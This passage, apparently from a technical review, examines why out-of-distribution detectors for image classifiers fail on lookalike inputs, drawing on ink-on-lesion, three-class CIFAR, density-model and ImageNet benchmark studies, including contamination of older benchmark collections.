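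Red ink might well cause a larger shift along such directions. A network trained on lesions has many features for reddish patches and their edges, and a line of red ink could activate them in combinations that no lesion produces. Black ink might activate fewer of them. This is a guess, but it would also explain the X-ray result, since a network trained on bright hearts would have more features for bright patches. Dietterich and Guyer make a similar comparison with kittens raised among only vertical or only horizontal lines, which later ignored a rod held in the direction they had not seen.

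As one of two remedies, Anthony and colleagues randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training pictures, which might make the network less sensitive to colour. With mild variation, a score based on the nearest training images improved for red ink and improved more for the other colours, but DICE, a logit-based score, became worse at detecting red. Strong variation also reduced the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

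The other remedy was to remove the five directions that best separated similar from dissimilar colours and compute the score from what remained. Anthony and colleagues found these directions using the charts and tested the method on ink, so it did not require examples of ink. It narrowed the gap for several scores, but not all.

That success is hard to reconcile with their explanation. In the invented example, removing direction A would leave a squared distance of 9 for red ink and 1 for black, making black ink even harder to detect. Perhaps the removed directions also contain a lot of irrelevant variation between photographs, which had been hiding the smaller shifts that ink causes. The remedy also requires pictures of similar marks in several colours, so it would help little with a kind of mark nobody had expected.

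### A mark beside the lesion

The familiarity hypothesis concerns a new object that replaces a known one. The ink study does not test this case, although its result seems to contradict the hypothesis, because the more familiar colour was easier to detect. In the study's images, the lesion and most of its familiar features remain in the picture. The added ink is a covariate shift, as defined earlier, because the lesion's correct label stays the same.

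For such a picture, the hypothesis predicts that logit scores will do badly whatever the colour, because most of the familiar features are still present. The chart results fit this prediction: MSP separated pictures with charts from ordinary ones only slightly better than guessing, at 0.57 and 0.55, and colour made little difference. MSP did better on ink, at about 0.70, possibly because ink covers part of the lesion or changes its apparent edge, but the study did not test this. It also did not include the maximum logit, the score that Dietterich and Guyer studied most closely.

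The study contradicts two broader claims. The first is that unfamiliar things become harder to detect as they come to resemble the training images. This held for birds and insects, where the whole object was new, but not for ink. The second is that the maximum logit is generally a better choice than the Mahalanobis distance. Dietterich and Guyer found that it was for new classes, but the distance was far better than MSP at detecting charts. Both results could arise because the distance responds to features unrelated to the class. This is a drawback when a branch crosses the Moon, but it helps when the task is to find the branch.

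The red-ink result is therefore no reason to expect a lookalike to be easy to detect. A direct test would replace the lesion with another object of the same size, red in some pictures and black in others. If the familiarity hypothesis is right, detectors that use logit scores should accept the red object more often than the black one.

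## Dogs shown to a network that knows only cats, trucks and aeroplanes

A lookalike is hardest to detect when its features match those of a trained class, as Mercury's matched the full Moon's in the invented detector. Li and colleagues came close to this situation with a real network, a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) trained on only the cats, trucks and aeroplanes from CIFAR-10's ten classes. It labelled about 95% of new pictures from these three classes correctly, and they then tested it on pictures of dogs.

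The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. On a two-dimensional map of the network's features, the dogs covered almost the same area as the cats.

### Why training did not require the difference

Suppose the network has learned features for fur, wheels and wings, and these already give each cat a 99% probability of "cat". The penalty on a cat picture is then only 0.01. A further feature that tracked a cat's short muzzle could at most remove that penalty, so training pushes only very weakly towards it. If dogs were a fourth class, training would push strongly towards a feature that differs between cats and dogs. Without one, a network that split a dog's probability evenly between "cat" and "dog" would incur a penalty of 0.69 on every dog and could not reduce it.

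The network may still have learned to represent the muzzle by accident, as Hermann and Lampinen's networks did with some irrelevant properties, and a two-dimensional map omits most of the directions in which features vary. The AUROC of 0.537 shows that one score failed, and the overlap on the map suggests but doesn't prove that others would too. A stricter test is to train a second classifier on the features of labelled cats and dogs, as Li and colleagues did with familiar and unfamiliar pictures for ImageNet networks. If even that classifier can't separate the two animals, an OOD score computed from the same features is unlikely to.

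A network can mistake an unfamiliar object for a familiar one even when the object doesn't resemble any class the network was trained on. Li and colleagues also trained LeNet-5, a small and much older design, to tell cars from trucks. It labelled many dogs as trucks, with confidence scores spread over the same range as those for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated these dogs from trucks. Some pattern that separates trucks from cars in small photographs presumably also occurs in photographs of dogs.

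### Unusual, uncertain or from elsewhere

Li and colleagues conclude that the usual scores measure the wrong thing. The user wants to know whether an image came from a different source than the training images. A feature score such as the Mahalanobis distance measures whether the image's features are unusual, and a logit score such as MSP measures, roughly, whether its label is uncertain. These properties often occur together, but an image from a different source can have typical features and a confident label, and an image from the same source can have unusual features or an uncertain label.

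| Picture shown to the three-class network | Features unusual? | Label uncertain? | From elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with cat-like features | No | No | Yes |
| Hairless cat from the training collection | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Cat asleep on a truck, from the training collection | Perhaps | Yes | No |

Feature scores can miss a dog because its features are ordinary, even though its class is new. They can also wrongly flag a hairless cat that belongs to the collection, since it lacks the fur that nearly all the other cats have and so may lie far from their average.

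Scores computed from logits can rank a dog as more familiar than a cat on a truck. If the logits for cat, truck and aeroplane are 5, 0 and 0 for the dog, and 3, 3 and 0 for the cat on the truck, the dog's MSP is 0.99 and the other picture's is 0.49, because two labels fit it equally well. The maximum logit (5 against 3) and the energy score (5.01 against 3.72) also rank the dog as more familiar. Any threshold on these scores that accepts the cat on the truck will therefore accept the dog. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in ImageNet, where pictures that contain several listed objects get unusually uncertain labels.

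Combining a feature score with a logit score can help when one detects unfamiliar inputs that the other misses. It can't help with a dog whose features coincide with a cat's, because the network computes the logits from those features, so the logits coincide too.

### Asking several networks

If one network's confidence is misleading, several networks might give different answers and reveal the problem. An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same pictures from different random starting weights. Bayesian methods generalize this idea by replacing the single set of weights with a probability distribution over all the sets that fit the training data, and averaging the predictions.

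Both methods can separate two kinds of uncertainty. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when every label has the same probability. For an ensemble,

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

The first term on the right, aleatoric uncertainty, comes from ambiguity in the image. The second, epistemic uncertainty, comes from not knowing which network is right. For example, two networks with the labels "cat" and "truck" might each give both labels 50% when shown the cat on the truck. The average prediction has an entropy of 0.69, but so does each network's own prediction, so the disagreement is 0. When shown some strange object, one network might give "cat" 99% and the other might give "truck" 99%. The average is again 50% for each label, with an entropy of 0.69, but each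 network's own entropy is only 0.06, so the disagreement is 0.63. A score based on disagreement would accept the first picture and reject the second, which MSP on the averaged probabilities could not do.

Using an ensemble deals with the cat on the truck but not necessarily with the dog. If every network in the ensemble has learned to recognize cats by their fur, they will all classify the dog as a cat. An ensemble helps only if its members have learned different features, and training them on the same pictures doesn't ensure that.

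Li and colleagues object more generally that epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model, which shrinks as the training data grow. For a simple model, uncertainty about a weight falls roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so a hundred times as many pictures of cats and trucks would leave about a tenth of the uncertainty. With unlimited familiar data, the uncertainty would disappear and the score would no longer flag anything, even though unfamiliar objects would be just as common.

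Researchers trained a Bayesian last layer on features from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, using progressively larger training sets. More data usually improves a classifier, but here it made the layer worse at detecting unfamiliar objects, and its performance approached that of an ordinary layer with fixed weights.

The experiment's setup favours the objection because only the last layer was treated as uncertain. A last layer has so few weights that enough data will determine them all, but a whole network has millions, and many different settings of them might label every cat and truck correctly while giving different predictions for dogs. More images of cats and trucks would not remove that disagreement. The argument therefore shows that model uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different quantities, but not that disagreement within a deep ensemble must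 vanish with enough data.

### Estimating how probable an image is

A classifier can ignore a dog's muzzle because it only has to choose a label. A density model instead learns how probable each possible image is under the training distribution, so a low value might seem to indicate an unfamiliar image. Density models need no labels, and many can also generate new images.

Li and colleagues object that an image's low probability under one source doesn't make another source more likely. By Bayes' rule, that depends on the ratio of the image's probability under the unfamiliar source to its probability under the familiar one, and a density model gives only the second.

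Their example replaces images with single numbers. Familiar numbers come from N(0,1), the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Unfamiliar numbers come from N(2,1), the same curve moved two units to the right. The ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar one at a number x is

e^(−(x − 2)²/2) / e^(−x²/2) = e^(2x − 2)

The numbers −2 and 1.5 have densities of 0.054 and 0.130 under the familiar curve, so a perfect density model of the familiar data ranks −2 as less familiar. But the ratio at −2 is e⁻⁶, so if both sources are equally common, −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar as unfamiliar. At 1.5 the ratio is e¹, so 1.5 is about 2.7 times as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar. The density model therefore ranks the two numbers in the wrong order.

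A model that fits the familiar data less well can be better at detecting unfamiliar data. Suppose the model is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an adjustable centre μ, whose correct value is 0. Moving the centre to the left makes the model fit the familiar numbers less well, but it also makes large numbers, which tend to be the unfamiliar ones, look less probable. Li and colleagues point out that the best detector has its centre infinitely far to the left. The table gives the AUROC for three centres, with a second column for unfamiliar numbers that lie to the left instead.

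| Centre of the model | Unfamiliar data from N(2,1) | Unfamiliar data from N(−2,1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| Infinitely far left | 0.921 | 0.079 |

The second column weakens the example as evidence against density models. Moving the centre to the left helps only if we already know that the unfamiliar numbers lie to the right. If they might lie on either side, the correct model is a sensible compromise, and an AUROC of 0.855 is still useful.

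With real images, a model can rate unfamiliar pictures as more probable than familiar ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) describes a density model called Glow that was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers. The test measured bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a more probable image. New CIFAR-10 pictures needed 3.46 bits per value and house numbers only 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in a picture, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model gave a typical house number roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times the probability of a typical CIFAR-10 picture.

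Two other kinds of density model behaved the same way, and so did models trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. The effect was not symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probabilities to CIFAR-10 pictures. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues partly explained the gap by the averages and variances of the two collections.

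Returning to single numbers shows how variance can have this effect. Suppose the familiar numbers come from N(0,1) and the unfamiliar ones from a much narrower distribution with the same centre and a standard deviation of 0.1. Every unfamiliar number then falls near the peak of the familiar density. A perfect density model has an AUROC of 0.06, which is far worse than guessing.

One proposed repair, called a typicality test, is to reject images whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. This would achieve little in one dimension, but pictures have thousands. If 3,072 values each come independently from N(0,1), the square root of the sum of their squares, called the norm, is nearly always close to 55. A picture with every value at 0 has the highest possible density, but its norm is 0, so a test based on the norm would reject it. However, Li and colleagues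 note that a test based on the average value would accept it, because typical pictures also average close to 0. Researchers still have to choose which property to test, and the right choice depends on what the unfamiliar images are like.

A density model can also be sensitive to distinctions that the user doesn't care about. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with a thousand breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If half the pictures show dogs and half show cats, each dog breed accounts for 0.05% of the set and each cat breed for 5%. A model that learned these frequencies exactly would rate an ordinary dog as a hundred times less probable than an ordinary cat, but this difference doesn't help a user who wants to detect horses as unfamiliar. In a test with photographs of faces, larger models that assigned higher probabilities to new faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10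 pictures.

A density model has to account for the whole picture, so its training puts at least some weight on representing the muzzle, which could help tell a dog from a cat. But a muzzle occupies few pixels, and grass, sky or a plain wall behind the animal can change the total probability far more. The house-number result suggests that simple properties of the whole image would often outweigh the muzzle.

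### High confidence far from the data

Two mathematical results often come up in discussions of whether OOD detection can work. The first concerns ReLU networks, which include most of the convolutional networks described so far. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that such a network gives some label almost 100% confidence when its input is scaled up far enough.

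The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Multiplying an image's pixel values by a growing number α eventually moves the image into a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. If the cat logit in this region is 0.2α + 1 and the truck logit is 0.1α + 3, both are 5 at α = 20, so the two labels are equally probable. At α = 100 the logits are 21 and 13, and the probability of "cat" is 99.97%. As α grows further, that probability approaches 100%.

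The theorem holds for almost every starting image, provided that no two classes have identical pixel weights within a region. Identical weights would be very unlikely in a trained network. The theorem also assumes that pixel values can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly apply to images, because their pixel values are bounded.

Their experiments suggest that the problem also occurs in practice. They scaled up images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits. They then clipped the pixel values to the permitted range, and more than 98% of the resulting images still received a confidence above 95%.

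Overconfidence far from the training data comes from the type of network. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on distance from the training examples, give every class nearly equal probability when an input is far from those examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) fixes the problem in ordinary networks by adding a specially designed extra class, whose probability eventually dominates the others as inputs move farther from the training data.

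The theorem and these remedies have little to do with lookalikes. A photograph of a dog lies close to the training data, unlike a cat photograph with its pixel values multiplied by eight, and the theorem does not cover images that close. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to be uncertain about noise images, including noise adjusted to provoke as much confidence as possible. Their results show that a remedy for distant images can do little for similar ones. The AUROCs are calculated from the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

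| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | With noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.850 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 objects | 0.856 | 0.852 |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.972 | 0.998 |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 0.883 | 0.912 |

Noise training made noise perfectly detectable and house numbers nearly so. It made no real difference for the CIFAR-100 objects, which count as near-OOD. Letters became somewhat easier to tell from digits, but they were still much harder to tell from digits than clothing was.

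### When detection cannot be learned

The second result does bear on lookalikes. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under several conditions, a detector trained only on familiar data can't be guaranteed to work. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), covers AUROC as well as error rates.

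Their definition of "learnable" is demanding. It starts with a family of possible detectors, such as all networks of a certain size, and a set of situations, each of which pairs a familiar source with an unfamiliar one. Detection is learnable if a single training procedure, given enough familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones, comes as close as we like to the best detector in the family in every situation in the set.

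If the set includes every conceivable situation, detection is not learnable for any useful family of detectors. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same input can come from either source. Suppose 20% of Moon pictures and 50% of planet pictures are so blurred that they look identical, so the detector must accept all of them or reject all of them. If planets make up 10% of the pictures in use, accepting the blurred ones causes an error on 5% of all pictures, and rejecting them causes an error on 18%. If planets make up half, accepting causes an error on 25% and rejecting on 10%, so rejecting is better. A training set of Moon pictures contains no information about how common planets will be, so enlarging it cannot show which choice is better.

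AUROC doesn't depend on how common the unfamiliar inputs are, but overlap is still a problem when the source of those inputs is unknown. In the bell-curve example, the best ranking has an AUROC of 0.921 if the unfamiliar numbers lie to the right, and the reverse ranking does equally well if they lie to the left. The training data are the same in both cases, and no single ranking can average more than 0.855 across them. Detection is therefore not learnable, by Fang and colleagues' definition, for a set that includes both cases.

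Fang and colleagues also prove that success can't be guaranteed even when the two sources never produce the same input. The proof assumes that the family of detectors has limited complexity, that its detectors can accept an unlimited number of different inputs, and that for each input at least one of them would reject it. Roughly, a limited family can't draw a separate boundary around every training example, and inputs from an unfamiliar source could fall in the gaps.

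If familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable for a large enough network when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible CIFAR-sized pictures, and a guarantee that holds as the training set grows without limit is of little use with 50,000 training images. A more useful result requires a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Under suitable conditions, far-OOD detection is then learnable, and a simple method that measures the distance to the nearest training examples will succeed with enough data. Fang and colleagues say that near-OOD tasks may involve overlap, and leave open when they are feasible.

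Clear photographs of dogs and cats don't overlap in this sense, since people can tell them apart. The overlap in the experiment was in the features. Most OOD scores use only the features or logits of a trained network, so if a dog and a cat produce the same features, these scores can't distinguish them, just as a detector can't distinguish two identical blurred pictures. The theorem then limits what the scores can do with that network, but it doesn't settle whether a differently trained network could separate the animals.

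### The case for imperfect scores

The strongest reply to Li and colleagues starts from their own bell-curve example. The probability that a number came from a source other than the bell curve depends on what that other source is. Someone who builds a detector without knowing which unfamiliar objects it will be shown cannot calculate that probability and has to measure something else. A score should therefore be judged by how closely its results match the right answers for the unfamiliar objects that turn up, not by whether it measures that probability.

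By that standard, the scores often do fairly well. Hein and colleagues' ordinary networks reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.97 with the MSP alone on the real images in the table above. Li and colleagues accept that current methods sometimes get reasonable benchmark results and that training on a wide range of classes generally improves them. A network with three classes is an extreme case, and Dietterich and Guyer detected new objects much better with a network trained on extra classes.

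Detection can also succeed despite the impossibility theorems, because they rule out a guarantee over a whole set of situations, not success in each one. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, describe the existing theory as far more pessimistic than practical experience. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of data has to suffice for every situation, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount can vary. Several of the negative results become positive under the non-uniform definition.

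Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, repeatedly trained a document classifier with one class left out, such as memos, forms or résumés, and then treated that class as unfamiliar. The Mahalanobis distance detected the missing class with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94, although the classifier had never needed to learn about it. This preprint by an independent researcher covers only four classes of document, but it shows that near-OOD detection does not always fail as badly as it did with the dogs.

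The same test also shows that the scores leave some of the available information unused. Balachandran trained a simple linear classifier on labelled familiar and unfamiliar documents, using measurements of how the output changed when parts of the network were switched off. This classifier reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99. Because it was trained on labelled unfamiliar documents, its results indicate how much information is available, but it is not a practical alternative to the scores.

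The reply is much weaker for lookalikes, because their resemblance to a trained class is what makes the score wrong. In a similar test on messages from online newsgroups, Balachandran left out a group about Macintosh hardware. Every detector without labelled examples scored between 0.51 and 0.60, and the linear classifier scored 0.88. The network contained much of the information that distinguished the new messages, but the detectors had no labelled examples to show which differences mattered.

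A developer can use the same procedure to test whether a score works for a particular set of classes, by leaving out each class in turn and retraining. The class has to be missing from the training data altogether. In Balachandran's first test, memos counted as unfamiliar although the network had trained on them, and one detector's AUROC was 0.326. After retraining without memos, the AUROC was 0.911. Even a correct test depends on which classes remain. Leaving cats out of the three-class network would show how a network trained only on vehicles handles an animal, not how one that also trained on cats handles a dog.

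## ImageNet classifiers tested on classes they were never taught

A network trained only on cats, trucks and aeroplanes can classify them while learning almost nothing about what separates a cat from a dog. ImageNet's thousand classes include more than a hundred dog breeds, so a network trained on them needs much finer features, which should also make new objects easier to detect. Researchers have tested this with many networks and detection scores, although several of their test sets turned out to be faulty.

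### Building the test

The familiar images usually come from ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 labelled photographs that the network did not train on. The threshold for FPR95 is set so that 95% of them, or 47,500, pass. The unfamiliar images come from another collection and should show none of ImageNet's thousand classes.

The difficulty depends heavily on the out-of-distribution (OOD) collection. Zhang and colleagues use two near-OOD collections for ImageNet. One is SSB-hard, whose classes lie close to ImageNet's in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific. The other is NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". AUROCs were often much lower on these two than on the far-OOD collections.

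Li and colleagues measured the FPR95 of 14 networks on one near-OOD collection, ImageNet-OOD, and on two that usually count as far-OOD, iNaturalist (nature photographs) and Textures (patterns such as stripes). For three of the networks, the table gives the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar, first with MSP and then with the maximum logit.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD (near) | iNaturalist (far) | Textures (far) |
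|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% / 85% | 74% / 73% | 71% / 57% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% / 80% | 70% / 70% | 66% / 54% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 70% / 71% | 63% / 62% | 55% / 47% |

The far-OOD images were easier to reject in every row, but most were still accepted. Averaged over all 14 networks and three collections, FPR95 was 66.5% for MSP and above 60% for each of the other three logit scores.

Similar performance looks better when measured by AUROC. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023), which introduced the collection, reports an average AUROC of 0.80 for MSP across 13 convolutional networks. But a threshold loose enough to accept 95% of familiar pictures has to accept some very odd ones, and it also accepts most unfamiliar pictures.

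### The best results, and the fur seal

Some combinations of network and score do far better. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) created NINCO in *In or Out?*, tested 26 networks on it, and averaged the FPR95 over its 64 classes. Pretraining here means training first on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes, and then on the usual thousand.

| Network | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
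|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT-B), pretrained | 51.9% | 37.8% | 27.5% |
| The same design, not pretrained | 69.5% | 67.7% | 60.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained | 47.2% | 41.1% | 49.6% |
| ResNet-50, not pretrained | 72.4% | 74.3% | 85.9% |

The Mahalanobis distance gave both the best and the worst results in the table, depending on the network. With the pretrained vision transformer, its average AUROC was 0.95, a strong result on a near-OOD collection.

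Performance varied widely between classes. The same detector, the best in the study, accepted 98% of the pictures of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often label as sea lions. It also accepted 91% of cat-faced spiders, which resemble barn spiders, and 84% of doughnuts, which resemble bagels.

The seal photographs contain enough detail to distinguish fur seals from sea lions. When Bitterwolf and colleagues gave them to a vision transformer that classifies all the ImageNet-21K classes, it labelled 92% of them "fur seal" and only 6% "sea lion". The failed detector had also been pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The acceptance rate alone can't show whether the later training on a thousand classes erased the distinction, or the features retained it and the Mahalanobis distance gave it too little weight.

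Pretraining also makes it harder to say what counts as unfamiliar, since the network may already have trained on some of the "new" classes. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no special advantage for pretrained networks on the NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K. Li and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K had sharply higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, which is drawn entirely from that collection, and they attribute the rise to the overlap.

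A detector that handles hard photographs can still fail on very simple images. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran 17 "unit tests" on artificial images, including plain black, white and grey ones, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted more than 10% of the images as in-distribution. With the pretrained ConvNeXt-B, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP rejected them all. A camera with a covered lens produces such images, so this test is needed even when a detector does well on natural photographs.

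### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO because the older collections contained many objects from ImageNet's thousand classes. They inspected 400 random images from each of twelve collections and left out unclear cases. The table shows eight of the twelve.

| "Unfamiliar" collection | Images containing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
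| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from class names. Places has a class called "hayfield", and ImageNet has one called "hay". Other errors come from individual pictures, such as a photograph of the sky with an aeroplane in it.

With such pictures, the test penalizes a detector for correctly recognizing an ImageNet object. One photograph shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, in front of some oranges, which are. A vision transformer confidently recognized the oranges, so its score passed the threshold and the test recorded an error. ResNet-50 labelled the same picture "squirrel monkey", but its confidence was low, so the test recorded a success.

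Even a perfect detector would therefore get a poor result. If it accepted familiar objects in Places at the usual rate of 95%, its measured FPR95 would be 0.595 × 95%, or about 57%. Contamination can also reverse a ranking. Suppose half of a collection shows familiar objects. Detector A accepts 90% of these images and 20% of the truly unfamiliar ones, so its measured rate is 55%. Detector B accepts 40% of the familiar images and 50% of the unfamiliar ones, so its measured rate is 45%. B appears better, but A would do better on a clean collection, where it would accept 20% of the images and B would accept 50%.

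When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the familiar objects from their sample of Species, a vision transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 percentage points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. The older tests had therefore understated how well both methods work, especially the Mahalanobis distance, which was the better of the two.

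The rankings on NINCO also differ from those on the older collections. For the pretrained vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance replaced ViM as the best method. (ViM adds a logit that grows when an image's features lie outside the directions in which the training features mainly vary.) Relative Mahalanobis, which subtracts the distance to the average of all training images, rose from sixth place to second. With MSP as the score, networks pretrained as part of CLIP did best on the older collections, but a ConvNeXt beat them on NINCO. However, NINCO also contains different objects, so removing familiar ones may not explain all of these changes.

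Bitterwolf and colleagues checked each of NINCO's 5,879 images themselves to make sure none contained an ImageNet class. They used a network's top five predictions for each image as a reminder of the thousand classes, and discarded any image they were unsure about. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still describes NINCO as a reliable benchmark because of these checks.

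The same fault probably affects some of Li and colleagues' far-OOD results. If about a quarter of the Textures images show familiar objects, and ConvNeXt V2-L accepts 95% of those, its FPR95 of 47% with the maximum logit would correspond to about 30% on the remaining images. The real correction may be smaller, because a network can miss a familiar object in the background. Li and colleagues also use the "striped" class in Textures as an example of failure, because logit scores were hardly better than chance at separating it from ImageNet pictures. But according to Bitterwolf and colleagues, pictures in that class often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so a confident "zebra" would be correct for those pictures.

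### New classes mixed with new styles

*OpenOOD* (2022) defines near-OOD collections as differing from the training images only in their classes, and far-OOD collections as also differing obviously in style or source. Far-OOD collections can make detectors look better than they are, because a score that responded only to style could do well without detecting any new classes.

To separate the two, Yang and colleagues took 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, whose makers collected its images the same way as those for the thousand classes. The researchers removed every class that was a broader or narrower version of one of the thousand, such as "frozen dessert", which includes "ice cream". They also removed all living things, because WordNet's categories for them overlap unpredictably. Finally, they removed objects that people can hardly tell apart in a photograph, such as violas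 and violins.

These exclusions made the labels more trustworthy, but they also ruled out many of the closest lookalikes, such as fur seals. Error rates on ImageNet-OOD may therefore be lower than they would be for a system that encounters such objects.

The table compares MSP with five other scores, averaged over the 13 networks. ASH-B sets the weaker features to zero and gives all the others the same value. In the last column, ImageNet-OOD images count as unfamiliar and sketches of the thousand classes count as familiar, because a sketch of a dog still shows a dog.

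| AUROC | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.410 |
| Energy score | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.399 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.307 |

On OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs from another source, ASH-B beat MSP by 0.055 and ViM beat it by 0.043, but both advantages disappeared on ImageNet-OOD. All the values in the last column are below 0.5, so every method tended to rate a sketch of a familiar object as stranger than a photograph of a new one, though MSP did so least.

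The two photograph collections might also differ in how hard their classes are. Yang and colleagues therefore also compared ImageNet-OOD with a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar classes. They used a separate network to match groups of images by their distance from ImageNet. At similar distances, the energy score, ViM and another recent method still detected the renditions more easily than the new classes.

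A single photograph shows the same sensitivity. ResNet-50 correctly labeled a picture of an ostrich with nearly 100% confidence, and ViM rated the picture as more familiar than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird, ResNet-50 was still 98% confident in the correct label, but ViM rated the picture as more familiar than only 62% of ImageNet-OOD.

They also computed the scores on untrained networks with random weights. No image is familiar to such a network, so the scores should be no better than chance, and on ImageNet-OOD they were no better. But blurred pictures still scored as unfamiliar, and noisy ones scored as more familiar than ordinary photographs. Some of the scores' response to image quality therefore doesn't depend on what a network has learned. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) draws its benchmark from ImageNet's own validation set, which should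 leave even less difference in style to affect a score.

Yang and colleagues conclude that recent methods bring little practical benefit over MSP. That conclusion fits the networks they tested, which were all convolutional and trained on ImageNet. It also fits Bitterwolf and colleagues' ResNet-50, but not their pretrained vision transformer, for which using the Mahalanobis distance instead of MSP nearly halved the FPR95.

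In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) argue that the best detection score depends on how a network arranges its features. They cite a study by Krumpl and colleagues that tested 21 detection methods on 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet with a different recipe. No method was best for every version. In their own tests, on smaller collections, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier predicted a shortlist of good scores from eight measurements of a network's features and weights, without using any unfamiliar images. Compared with using the strongest single score throughout, the shortlist reduced the gap to the best available score by 55% to 80%. If this also works for large networks, developers could choose a score before they know what unfamiliar objects to expect.

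### How much the features could reveal

Li and colleagues estimated how well any score could separate familiar from unfamiliar images using a network's features. They trained a linear classifier on the features of images labelled familiar or unfamiliar, tested it on other images from the same collections, and treated its AUROC as an upper bound.

They applied this to 12 networks of increasing size and training data. The largest was ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a very large set of unlabeled images. On ImageNet-OOD, its upper bound was still more than 5% short of a perfect AUROC, and the shortfall shrank only slowly as the networks grew. The shortfall is the share of pairs, each with one familiar and one unfamiliar image, that are ranked in the wrong order, not the share of unfamiliar images that would pass a threshold.

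Li and colleagues call this remaining error irreducible, but the measurement doesn't quite establish that. A linear classifier can miss a difference that a curved boundary would capture, and earlier layers may contain information that the last layer has lost. The Mahalanobis distance is not linear, so it could in principle exceed the bound. In their tests, though, the best of six ordinary scores was consistently below the bound.

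Much of the gap between the ordinary scores and the bound came from irrelevant features. For four networks, Li and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the directions in feature space that worked best for a given collection of unfamiliar images. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so a developer would have to know in advance which unfamiliar objects to expect.

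Across 54 networks, the AUROC of MSP rose roughly in line with ImageNet accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that, AUROC varied more among networks with similar accuracy and depended more on their pretraining data.

### New objects or wrong answers

All these tests count a detector as successful when it rejects a new object and accepts a familiar one, even if the network has mislabeled the familiar one. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong standard for safety. They say researchers should judge a monitor, a program that runs beside a network and blocks its unsafe answers, by how many wrong answers it stops.

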